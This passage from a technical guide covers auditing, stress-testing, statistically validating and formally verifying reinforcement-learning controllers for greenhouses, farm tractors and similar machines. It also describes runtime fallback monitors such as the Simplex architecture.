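Engineers can train a policy to avoid conditions that they know the simulator models poorly. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss fusion device. Their simulator stopped a run whenever the plasma entered such conditions, and the reward penalized the controller for it. The simulator also included the delays, noise and voltage errors of the real equipment. The controller then worked on the real machine without further training.

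Simple simulators can also be good enough for training a controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a cooling controller trained in a simplified heat model that engineers had calibrated on measurements from a building. Over two months in that building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

### The audit report

A usable report lets another engineer repeat the audit and disagree with it. It should contain:

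- the versions of the policy, reward and simulator, with every weight, the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending an episode;
- the return of the policy and the baseline in the same conditions, split by component, with the variation between training runs;
- the actions in each operating condition, with the number of observations;
- the source, unit and time scale of every component in the real records, with proxies marked;
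- the calibration error for every window, including those that got worse, and any parameter at the edge of its range;
- a decision tree for each actuator, its fit, and the steps it reproduces worst;
- the results of the four tests for exploitation;
- every loophole found and how the team closed it.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Reward Hacking Detection* recommends keeping a record of loopholes so that auditors and regulators can check it. It also warns that closing one loophole may lead the system to another, so the team should repeat the audit after each retraining.

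Any of these findings should stop a release until someone has explained and fixed it:

- The return is higher than the baseline's, but an independent measure of the outcome is worse.
- Nobody can give a physical explanation for a large gain.
- The advantage over the baseline disappears in a calibrated or second simulator, or under plausible changes to the physics.
- The policy relies on an input that the real system lacks, or earns much of its return in conditions that the calibration data don't cover.
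- A protective action, such as heating in frost or braking near a person, is missing in some condition, however rare.
- An actuator depends strongly on an input that should be irrelevant, like the lamps that seem to follow the wind.

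## Testing for failures and estimating how often they occur

A controller that passes its audit can still fail in conditions that nobody has tested. The team has to find those failures and estimate how often they will occur, which takes two different methods. It finds failures by searching for the worst conditions it can create. To estimate their rate, it has to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use, or correct for the difference. Finding ten simulated tractor crashes in a day of searching is a good result, but it doesn't show how often the tractor will crash in use.

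*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual software checks, such as source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, don't work for neural networks, whose behaviour may depend on hundreds of millions of learned numbers. It recommends testing whole systems in simulation.

### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is a search for disturbances that make a system break a stated requirement. Disturbances are things the controller doesn't choose, such as wind, sensor noise or a person's path. Random trials may take far too long to hit a rare failure, so the search needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes one such measure, *robustness*, for requirements in temporal logic. Robustness is positive when a run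 meets the requirement, close to zero in a near miss and negative in a failure. If the tractor must stay 3 metres from people, the robustness is its closest approach minus 3 metres. A run that came within 3.4 metres scores 0.4, so the search tries variations of that run before variations of one that scores 20.

This measure has to come from the requirement, not from the training reward. In the greenhouse with its sensor beside the heating pipe, the heat pulses that chill the crop earn more reward than steady heating. A search for low returns would therefore avoid them, while a search for cold plants would find them quickly. Every other test metric also has to come from the requirement, because training favors behavior that exploits errors in the reward.

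### A person, dust and a slope

Here is one search for the tractor, with invented numbers.

1. **Write the requirement.** The tractor must stop before it reaches a person in its path. The robustness is the gap in metres when it stops, and a negative gap means a collision.
2. **List the disturbances and their probabilities.** In 0.1% of encounters, the person steps out of tall crop 4 metres ahead. In 5%, dust cuts the cameras' range from 8 metres to 5. In 10%, the ground slopes down at 7 degrees, which is within the operating limits.
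3. **Run the controller.** With the same brakes as in the operating-limits example, the tractor stops in 3.3 metres from 10 km/h on flat ground. On the slope, gravity cancels more than half of the braking, so it needs 6.2 metres.
4. **Score each run and try worse variations.** The table shows what the search would find.
5. **Replay each failure, fix the cause and search again.**

| Disturbance | Gap | Share of encounters |
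|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 m | 85% |
| Dust | 1.7 m | 4.5% |
| Slope | 1.8 m | 9.5% |
| Person steps out close by | 0.7 m | 0.09% |
| Dust and slope | −1.2 m | 0.5% |
| Person steps out close by, and slope | −2.2 m | 0.01% |

No single disturbance causes a collision, so a team that varied one condition at a time would see the tractor pass every test. Slowing to 7 km/h on the slope brings the stopping distance back to 3.3 metres and prevents both failures.

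The table assumes that the policy holds its speed and brakes as soon as the cameras could see the person. A learned policy may do neither, and the detector may fail in other ways. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* mentions an autonomous tractor whose laser-scanner software failed when weeds or other objects blocked the view. Such failures are hard to simulate well. Simulating a person pushing through maize requires both realistic images and an accurate model of how plants bend on contact, but according to *Agri-Sim* (2026), existing farm simulators tend to specialise, for instance in one of these.

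### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest robustness would pick the person who steps out close by on a slope, because that gap is the worst. But dust on a slope is about 50 times as common. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances at each step. Its reward is

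$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here d is how far the run was from a failure, and p is the probability of disturbance x in state s. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest return. With a failure reward R_E of 100, the run with dust on the slope has a return of 94.7, and the run with the close person on the slope has a return of 90.7.

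The adversary's reward can be wrong too. If the failure reward R_E is 0, dust on the slope returns −5.3, but the slope alone returns −4.2, because it is more likely and the penalty for the near miss is only 1.8 points. The adversary would then learn to produce near misses. Lee and colleagues note that R_E must be large enough to prevent this.

They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They had only the compiled program and couldn't read its internal state, so the adversary controlled the simulator's random numbers. A farm could test a purchased tractor controller in the same way, if the manufacturer supplied it with a simulator. A second version of the method runs the new system and an older one in parallel and looks for cases where only the new one fails. For the greenhouse, these would be the nights when the learned controller lets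 the crop freeze but the old rules would have kept it warm.

These searches tend to converge on a single failure and miss other kinds, as noted in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A team can fix or exclude each failure it finds and then search again from different starting conditions.

A newer approach replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts camera video. *StressDream* (2026) steers these predictions towards bad outcomes to expose weaknesses in robot policies. It also predicted failures for some recorded runs that had succeeded. Many of those runs looked risky, but a model steered towards bad outcomes could also predict failures that wouldn't really happen, so it makes sense to try to reproduce each one in a physics simulator or on the robot.

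### Scenario coverage

If a search finds no failures, the team needs to know how much of the range of conditions it explored. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the tests fill that range, such as the size of the largest region without a test. If the tractor has run on slopes of 0, 1, 2 and 7 degrees, for example, the gap between 2 and 7 shows where to test next.

Five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen runs can cover every pair of levels from any two conditions. Those runs would include dust with a steep slope, for example, but could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. One starting point is the set of test methods and criteria for autonomous farm machinery from NARO, Japan's agricultural research organisation, which *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) cites.

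Testing a controller across a wide range of conditions doesn't establish how often it will fail in use. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a hand-written controller for a simulated robot arm on 10,000 evenly spread combinations of friction, weight and other conditions, and it succeeded in 33%. In another 10,000 tests, concentrated where success and failure were both common, it succeeded in 64%. The rate rose because the mix of conditions changed, not because the controller improved, and neither figure is an estimate of how often the arm would drop something in a factory.

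### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

$$P(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours, a team therefore needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. U.S. Sugar's five tractors would take almost seven years to reach that total, even if they never stopped. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 474,000 hours in total.

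The number of failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below one run in 100,000 depends on the formula used. The 3/n rule requires 300,000 runs because it uses the fact that each run either fails or doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound given by Corso and colleagues, would require about 18 billion.

The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in use and that the controller stays the same, so strictly, the count starts again every time the team retrains the controller.

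### Importance sampling

A simulator can run through hours faster than a real tractor, but it still wastes most of them on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of disturbance x and q(x) is its probability in the tests, each failure counts with weight p/q:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

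In the tractor example, dust on a slope occurs in 0.5% of encounters. A thousand ordinary runs would contain about five such failures, and the estimated failure rate would typically be off by 45%. Suppose the team instead simulates dust in half of the runs and, independently, the slope in half. About 250 runs then have both and fail. Each counts as 0.005/0.25 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimate is 250 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.5%. The typical error falls to about 5%, which would take about 66,000 ordinary runs to achieve.

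Now suppose that low sun also causes a collision by blinding the cameras in 1% of encounters, but the team hasn't thought of it. The true failure rate is about 1.5%. If the tests never include low sun, the estimate stays at 0.5%, with a misleadingly small error margin. Corso and colleagues state the rule that tests must give every disturbance that leads to failure some chance of occurring.

In practice, a tiny chance of sampling a failure condition is not enough for a reliable estimate. If low sun appears in one test run out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none. If it appears once, the resulting failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimate is correct on average over many batches, but most batches give a third of the true rate.

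Very large weights are therefore a warning sign. The team can limit every weight to 10 by keeping 10% of its runs for ordinary conditions. About ten of 10,000 runs would then have low sun.

Some methods both search for failures and estimate how often they occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) models which conditions cause failure, then uses the model to find individual failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall probability of failure. The results also depend on which disturbances the team includes.

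### One summer is a small sample

A greenhouse controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 8,832 decisions in a 92-day summer. These are not 8,832 independent trials, because they share the same heatwave, the same pests and the same slowly drifting sensor. If any two of m decisions have a correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

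independent decisions. With ρ = 0.01, the summer is worth 99 independent decisions, and with ρ = 0.1 it is worth ten. Recording every minute instead of every quarter of an hour would barely change these numbers.

For a failure that depends on the whole season, such as one that happens only in a drought, each summer is one trial. Ten summers without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26% of summers. Simulated weather helps if the weather model produces realistic droughts, but replaying the same six years of records with different random numbers still gives only six trials.

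### Comparing two controllers

The fairest way to compare two controllers is to run them in the same weather. Suppose a learned controller earns €1.50 per square metre a year more than the old rules, averaged over ten simulated years. If each controller ran on a different set of ten years, and profits vary between years with a standard deviation of €8, the standard error of the difference would be about €3.60, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If both ran on the same ten years, and the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of only €2, the standard error is about €0.63 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about €0.10 to €2.90.

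Chance also affects training, since the network starts from random numbers and explores at random. Training five times with different random seeds produces five different policies, and the spread in their performance indicates how much the result of the next retraining may vary. The policy the team installs needs its own test across many weather years. If the team picks the best of the five, it should retest that policy on years not used in the choice, because the top score is partly luck.

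In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers typically compare robot-arm policies with only 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few for statistically significant conclusions. If two policies succeed in 80% and 60% of 25 trials each, the 20-point difference between them has a margin of error of 25 points.

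### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the policy runs on the computer that will go into the machine. A simulator sends it sensor signals and receives its commands in real time. This can reveal delays, wiring mistakes and mismatched units that don't show up in a desktop simulation. The Volvo wheel loader had a timing problem of this kind, since it could correct its course only a tenth as often as in training.

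The team can also unplug a sensor, freeze a temperature reading or delay the camera images. At 10 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 56 centimetres to the tractor's stopping distance. Because these tests run in real time, they are better for checking a few hundred chosen cases than for estimating a failure rate. The failures from the earlier searches are good candidates. The tests can't expose errors in the simulated soil or dust.

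### Correcting simulated rates with real data

A failure rate estimated in a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator, however many runs it is based on. Calculated rates likewise depend on their assumptions. For the strawberry robot with ultraviolet lamps, Adam and colleagues calculated that an average person detector would cut the probability of injury about tenfold, and a high-performance one about a hundredfold. They assumed that the better detector recognises people 99% of the time, and also assumed the probabilities that people approach the robot. The result helps in choosing a detector but doesn't predict how many people will get hurt.

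A controller that succeeds in one simulator can fail in another. A robot-arm model that Kim fine-tuned succeeded in 97.65% of tests in one simulator and in none of 68 in another. Kim attributes the difference to the simulators, but the second set of tests also used different industrial scenarios. All seven learned models in the study scored zero on those tests, so the test set-up may partly explain the result.

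Calibrating the simulator reduces such errors, and a team can also correct the estimate itself. It runs n real tests, simulates the same n cases, and then simulates N more. The corrected average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where Y is a real result and f a simulated one. If the extra simulations average 90% success, and the paired cases average 88% in simulation and 73% in reality, the estimate is 90 − 15 = 75%.

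How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also scales the simulated results. Even with unlimited simulation, this version can reduce the variance of the estimate only to 1 − ρ² of its original value. Each real test is then as informative as about five real tests without simulation when ρ is 0.9, but only about 1.3 when ρ is 0.5.

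| System | Paired tests | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions, distance to nearest vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as about 807 real tests |
| Robot arm, single-task policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real tests |
| Robot arm, general policy, four object positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real tests |
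| Same policy, three easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The car had favourable conditions because the simulator reconstructed the same drives and used the same policy. The four-legged robot gained almost nothing, and it is the closest of these to the greenhouse and tractor controllers because its policy came from reinforcement learning in a simulator. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to learn a mapping from simulated to real results, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say matching the improved estimate would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for learning. The variance fell by only 6%, equivalent to about 13 extra tests.

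The methods also differ in how reliable their error margins are. Badithela and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals hold for small samples, provided the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use. When they tried the method that Luo and colleagues use, its intervals contained the true value less often with more simulations.

Both corrections are for averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide rare dangers. Sixty real tests without a collision only rule out a collision rate above about 5%, and more simulation doesn't change what those tests show. A team can instead correct the simulated rate of near misses, which happen often enough to count. But few near misses don't guarantee few collisions, because if low sun blinds its camera, the tractor may hit someone without warning.

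## Formal verification of learned controllers

Tests cover only the conditions that engineers run, while *formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every case in a stated region, including rare ones. Engineers can try to prove two kinds of statement about a learned controller.

The first kind concerns the network alone and requires that, for every input in a region, the output stays in an acceptable set. For example, whenever the greenhouse air is below 5 °C, the heating valve must be at least 10% open.

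The second kind is about the closed loop of controller and physical process over time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this problem by a set of initial states I, a model of the process, the possible disturbances W, a time step, a number of steps T and a set of unsafe states A for each step. If F is the model, π the policy and w the disturbance, the loop is safe when

$$s_0\in I,\quad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,\pi(s_t),w_t),\quad w_t\in W\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_t\notin A_t\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T$$

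For the greenhouse, this might mean that a crop at 18 °C at dusk never falls below 10 °C before dawn, as long as the outdoor temperature stays above −10 °C. A controller can satisfy the first statement but violate the second, because a valve that is 10% open may not supply enough heat.

### Interval bounds by hand

Here is an invented network for the heating valve. Input x₁ measures how far the air is below its target and x₂ how cold it is outside, both scaled from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise (a *ReLU*):

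$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=0.2+0.6h_1-0.6h_2$$

The output y is the valve opening. The engineers want to prove that it is at least 0.1 for all inputs between 0 and 1.

*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. For the upper bound, it does the reverse.

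| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | −0.4 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The valve never closes below 0.2, but the interval lower bound is −0.4, so the proof fails. That bound combines h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires both to be 1. These values can't occur together, but interval bounds track each unit's range separately and ignore how the units are related. In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

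It helps to split each input's range in half, which gives four boxes to check. In the box with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at least 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. The other three boxes give the same lower bound, which proves the requirement.

### Exact methods and their cost

A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program finds its exact minimum. In the example, h₁ is always on, so there are two cases. When h₂ is off, y is 0.2 + 0.6(x₁ + x₂), which is at least 0.2, and when h₂ is on, y is always 0.8.

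*Satisfiability solving* searches these cases for a counterexample, here an input with y below 0.1. If no case contains one, the requirement holds. *Mixed-integer programming* describes the same choice with a variable a that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. With z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the rules for h₂ are

$$h_2\ge 0,\qquad h_2\ge z,\qquad h_2\le a,\qquad h_2\le z+1-a$$

The constants in the last two rules come from the interval bounds on z, so better bounds make the program easier to solve.

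Verifying a network can be slow because there can be so many cases to check. A network with 300 units that could each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

*Branch and bound* avoids checking most of the cases by trying a faster approximation first. If a can be any fraction between 0 and 1, the rules above limit h₂ to at most (x₁ + x₂)/2. The output is then at least 0.2 + 0.3(x₁ + x₂), which proves the requirement without any split. When the approximation can't prove the requirement, the program splits one unit or one input range and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the requirement for every part or found a counterexample.

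### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard example is ACAS Xu, which is related to the ACAS X warning system and recommends turns to avoid other aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible recommendations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a satisfiability solver that could handle these networks, which were ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

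The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved all 186 checks, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but the best tools also compute better bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound.

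Verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure and more than 3,000 correct results, while a tool that came fourth had 94 failures. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real controllers round numbers. It therefore makes sense to confirm an important proof with a second tool, run every counterexample on the real control program, and prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary.

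### Reachable sets

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists three existing ways to check the closed loop: sampling, certificates and reachability analysis. Sampling can find failures but cannot rule them out. Reachability analysis computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that these sets are approximate because nobody can check every behaviour of a system with infinitely many states.

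1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Bound the network's outputs for that set.
3. Use the physical model to find a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set doesn't overlap the unsafe states, and repeat.

If the sets contain no unsafe states, the real loop will also avoid those states, provided the model is correct. If the sets do include unsafe states, the loop may be unsafe or the sets may be too large.

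Approximation errors feed into the next step, so they can build up quickly. Suppose a greenhouse starts within 1 °C of its target, and the controller removes half the difference at each step. After ten steps, the true difference is at most 0.001 °C. But if the verification program treats the temperature and the correction as independent intervals, it includes the impossible case where the temperature is 1 °C too high and the correction adds another 0.5 °C. The computed range therefore grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 °C after ten.

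Better tools track how the correction depends on the temperature. If they can show that the correction is within 0.05 °C of half the difference, the range settles at about ±0.1 °C. The tools can also split the initial states into smaller boxes, but each box needs a separate calculation.

Another way to limit the growth is to combine forward sets with backward sets, which contain the earlier states that could lead to a chosen set. If the forward set from the initial states and the backward set from the unsafe states don't overlap at some step in between, no trajectory connects them. *The FABRIC Strategy* uses this combination, which improved the performance of reachability analysis in the paper's tests.

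### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate replaces the chain of sets with one function. A *barrier certificate* B has to meet three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after one more step, whatever the disturbance.

A barrier certificate proves safety using a function B of the system's state that is positive in every unsafe state. The system starts where B is at most 0, and each step keeps B at most 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

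Suppose a tractor drives towards a person standing still. The gap is d metres, the speed is v metres per second, and the network can either hold its speed or brake at 2 metres per second every second. The braking distance is v²/4, so a natural certificate is

$$B(d,v)=\frac{v^2}{4}-d$$

B is positive if the tractor has hit the person, and at most 0 if it can still stop in time. During braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so B doesn't change. At 10 km/h, the braking distance is 1.93 metres, and the tractor travels another 0.28 metres if it holds its speed for a 0.1-second step. The third condition therefore holds at this speed if the network brakes at every gap below 2.21 metres.

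The certificate reduces verifying the closed loop to checking a network with two inputs, which current tools can often do in seconds. A certificate for a real system would also have to account for the brakes' half-second delay and a person's movement.

A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall at every step from any other state where V is at most some limit c:

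$$V(F(s,\pi(s)))<V(s)$$

If V and the closed loop are continuous and the region V ≤ c is closed and bounded, every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and approaches the target. For the greenhouse that halves its temperature difference at each step, the squared difference works as V because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

Lyapunov functions suit steering, where the distance from the row should go to zero. A barrier function is usually better for a greenhouse, because changing weather keeps the climate inside from settling.

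### Training a network with its certificate

For most systems, nobody can write down a certificate by hand. Engineers can make it a second neural network and train it together with the policy:

1. Sample states and penalise both networks wherever a condition fails.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole region for violations.
3. Add the violations to the training data and repeat.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that there are none.

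For a barrier, the penalty in step 1 could be

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{s\in I}\max(0,B(s))+\sum_{s\in A}\max(0,\epsilon-B(s))+\sum_{B(s)\le 0}\max\bigl(0,B(F(s,\pi(s)))\bigr)$$

where ε is a small margin. A penalty of zero on the samples doesn't prove anything about the states in between, so the second step is essential. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues report contains trained safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. In the 12 checks they scored, the best tools proved six certificates and found counterexamples to the other six.

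The loop may never finish, and a failure doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because a different certificate might work. The proof also depends on the model used in training. In another benchmark, two tools settled all 80 checks of a Lyapunov function for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. The checks replaced the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so the 68 proofs apply to that network.

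### What the tools can prove in 2026

The main comparison of tools for verifying closed loops is an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 tasks. No controller had more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The table shows a selection.

| Task | States | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 in 5 seconds | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
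| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 50 in 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 in 6 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 30 in 6 seconds | Four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 in 10 seconds | One tool proved it for under 3% of the initial region |
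| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 in 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full initial region |

The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. The pole has a third as many states as the quadrotor but ten times as many control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent steps make the bounds looser. They attribute the docking failure to the docking task's safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance.

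The training method can greatly affect how long a proof takes. With the tool CORA, the proof for the robot took 412 seconds after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds after training that updated the network on whole sets of states. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

Size is less of an obstacle when verifying a network alone. Ladner and colleagues report proofs for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each proof covers only small changes to one image.

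### Greenhouses and cameras

The tomato model of van Laatum and colleagues has 27 states, more than twice as many as the quadrotor. With five-minute steps, a ten-hour night takes 120 steps, and the 40 days a tomato needs take 11,520.

Splitting the initial region would quickly become impractical. The slower of the two quadrotor proofs used 1,024 boxes. Halving the range of each greenhouse state would give 134 million boxes, which would take 14 years to verify at the same rate. A greenhouse may be easier to verify than this suggests, because its temperatures change slowly and tend to even out, which slows the growth of errors. Still, a proof about a whole season with the full model looks infeasible.

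A proof about one frosty night is more realistic. Engineers could use a model with a few states, such as the temperatures of the pipes, air and plants, and treat its errors as disturbances. If the model's predictions are never wrong by more than 0.1 °C per step in the real records, the proof could allow errors of up to 0.15 °C. The proof would then apply to the real greenhouse as long as the errors stay within that limit.

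With cameras, the first difficulty is stating the requirement. A rule might be "brake for every image that shows a person within 8 metres", but nobody can write that set of images as ranges of pixel values. Researchers instead prove that small changes to a picture don't change the answer. In one benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a camera shakes on a working tractor. In another, on traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in 36 of 45 checks and proved none.

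A second approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates its images. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from such images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. Nine tools solved all 60 checks on it. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces low sun on a wet runway, they don't apply to those conditions.

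### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the model, and small changes to the model can reverse the result. In one of the competition's tasks, a pendulum has to reach a range of angles within half a second and stay there. Three tools proved that it does so if the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumed continuous updates, and in its model the pendulum arrived too late.

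A verification result can also depend on how people are assumed to behave. Another task concerns a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For one starting speed, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot responds with the worst permitted one.

A proof covers only the stated property. In a greenhouse, proving that the sensor beside the heating pipe stays warm wouldn't show that the plants do. Even a proof that the plants never freeze wouldn't show that the reward is right, because the controller might still waste gas or ruin the fruit with damp air.

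However, some of the most important safety decisions are small problems. Whether a tractor must brake depends mainly on distance and speed. Every tool finished the similar car-following task in under four seconds. A proof can also cover cases that tests would probably miss. Suppose a braking network fails only when speed and distance each fall within a particular thousandth of their ranges. Ten thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing the fault, but a correct verifier can't prove the requirement while the fault exists.

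### When the effort is justified

Verification is worth trying when the possible harm is severe, the requirement involves a few measured quantities, and the network is small or the team can make it small. This is a reason to separate the tractor's vision system from the program that decides when to brake. The team can then prove that the braking program is correct for every distance and speed, and test the vision system statistically.

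A team can sensibly start by checking properties of the network alone, such as "the valve opens in frost". These checks are quick enough to repeat after each retraining, and a counterexample is useful even if the proof never succeeds. A closed-loop proof needs a model with known error limits, so the team should first calibrate the simulator and search it for failures. Certificates take more work, but they may be worth it if the team also wants a verified safety filter.

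Proofs are a poor use of time when the goal is something like profit or yield, where an occasional bad result is acceptable, or when the controller is a large network that steers directly from camera images. They may also be unnecessary where a simpler device can prevent the harm. The separate frost thermostat, for example, has a single threshold, so engineers can check its logic without verifying any neural network.

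## Protection while the controller is running

A policy that has passed every test can still meet conditions that nobody tested, so something must be able to overrule it. Usually, the learned controller proposes an action, a monitor checks it, and a trusted fallback controller takes over if the action fails the check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The fallback can be less capable than the learned controller. The tractor's fallback, for example, only has to stop the machine, so it is simple enough to check thoroughly.

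### Switching to a fallback

The *Simplex* architecture switches between two complete controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers on critical systems. The design starts with the fallback. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from there on. Here is the procedure for a greenhouse, with invented numbers:

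1. **Set the limit.** The air must stay above 5 °C.
2. **Find the recoverable states.** The fallback turns the heating fully on, but the pipes take half an hour to warm up. On the coldest permitted night the greenhouse loses 4 °C an hour, so the fallback must start at 7 °C or above.
3. **Allow for the time between checks.** The air can lose another 1 °C in a 15-minute step, so the monitor switches at 8 °C.
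4. **Decide when to switch back.** If the learned controller resumes at 8.1 °C, the two controllers may alternate all night. Waiting until 12 °C makes this less likely.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control forever once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after an unsafe action.

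A fixed threshold isn't enough for a moving machine. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates the region the vehicle could reach next, and switches to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle or a region another vehicle could reach.

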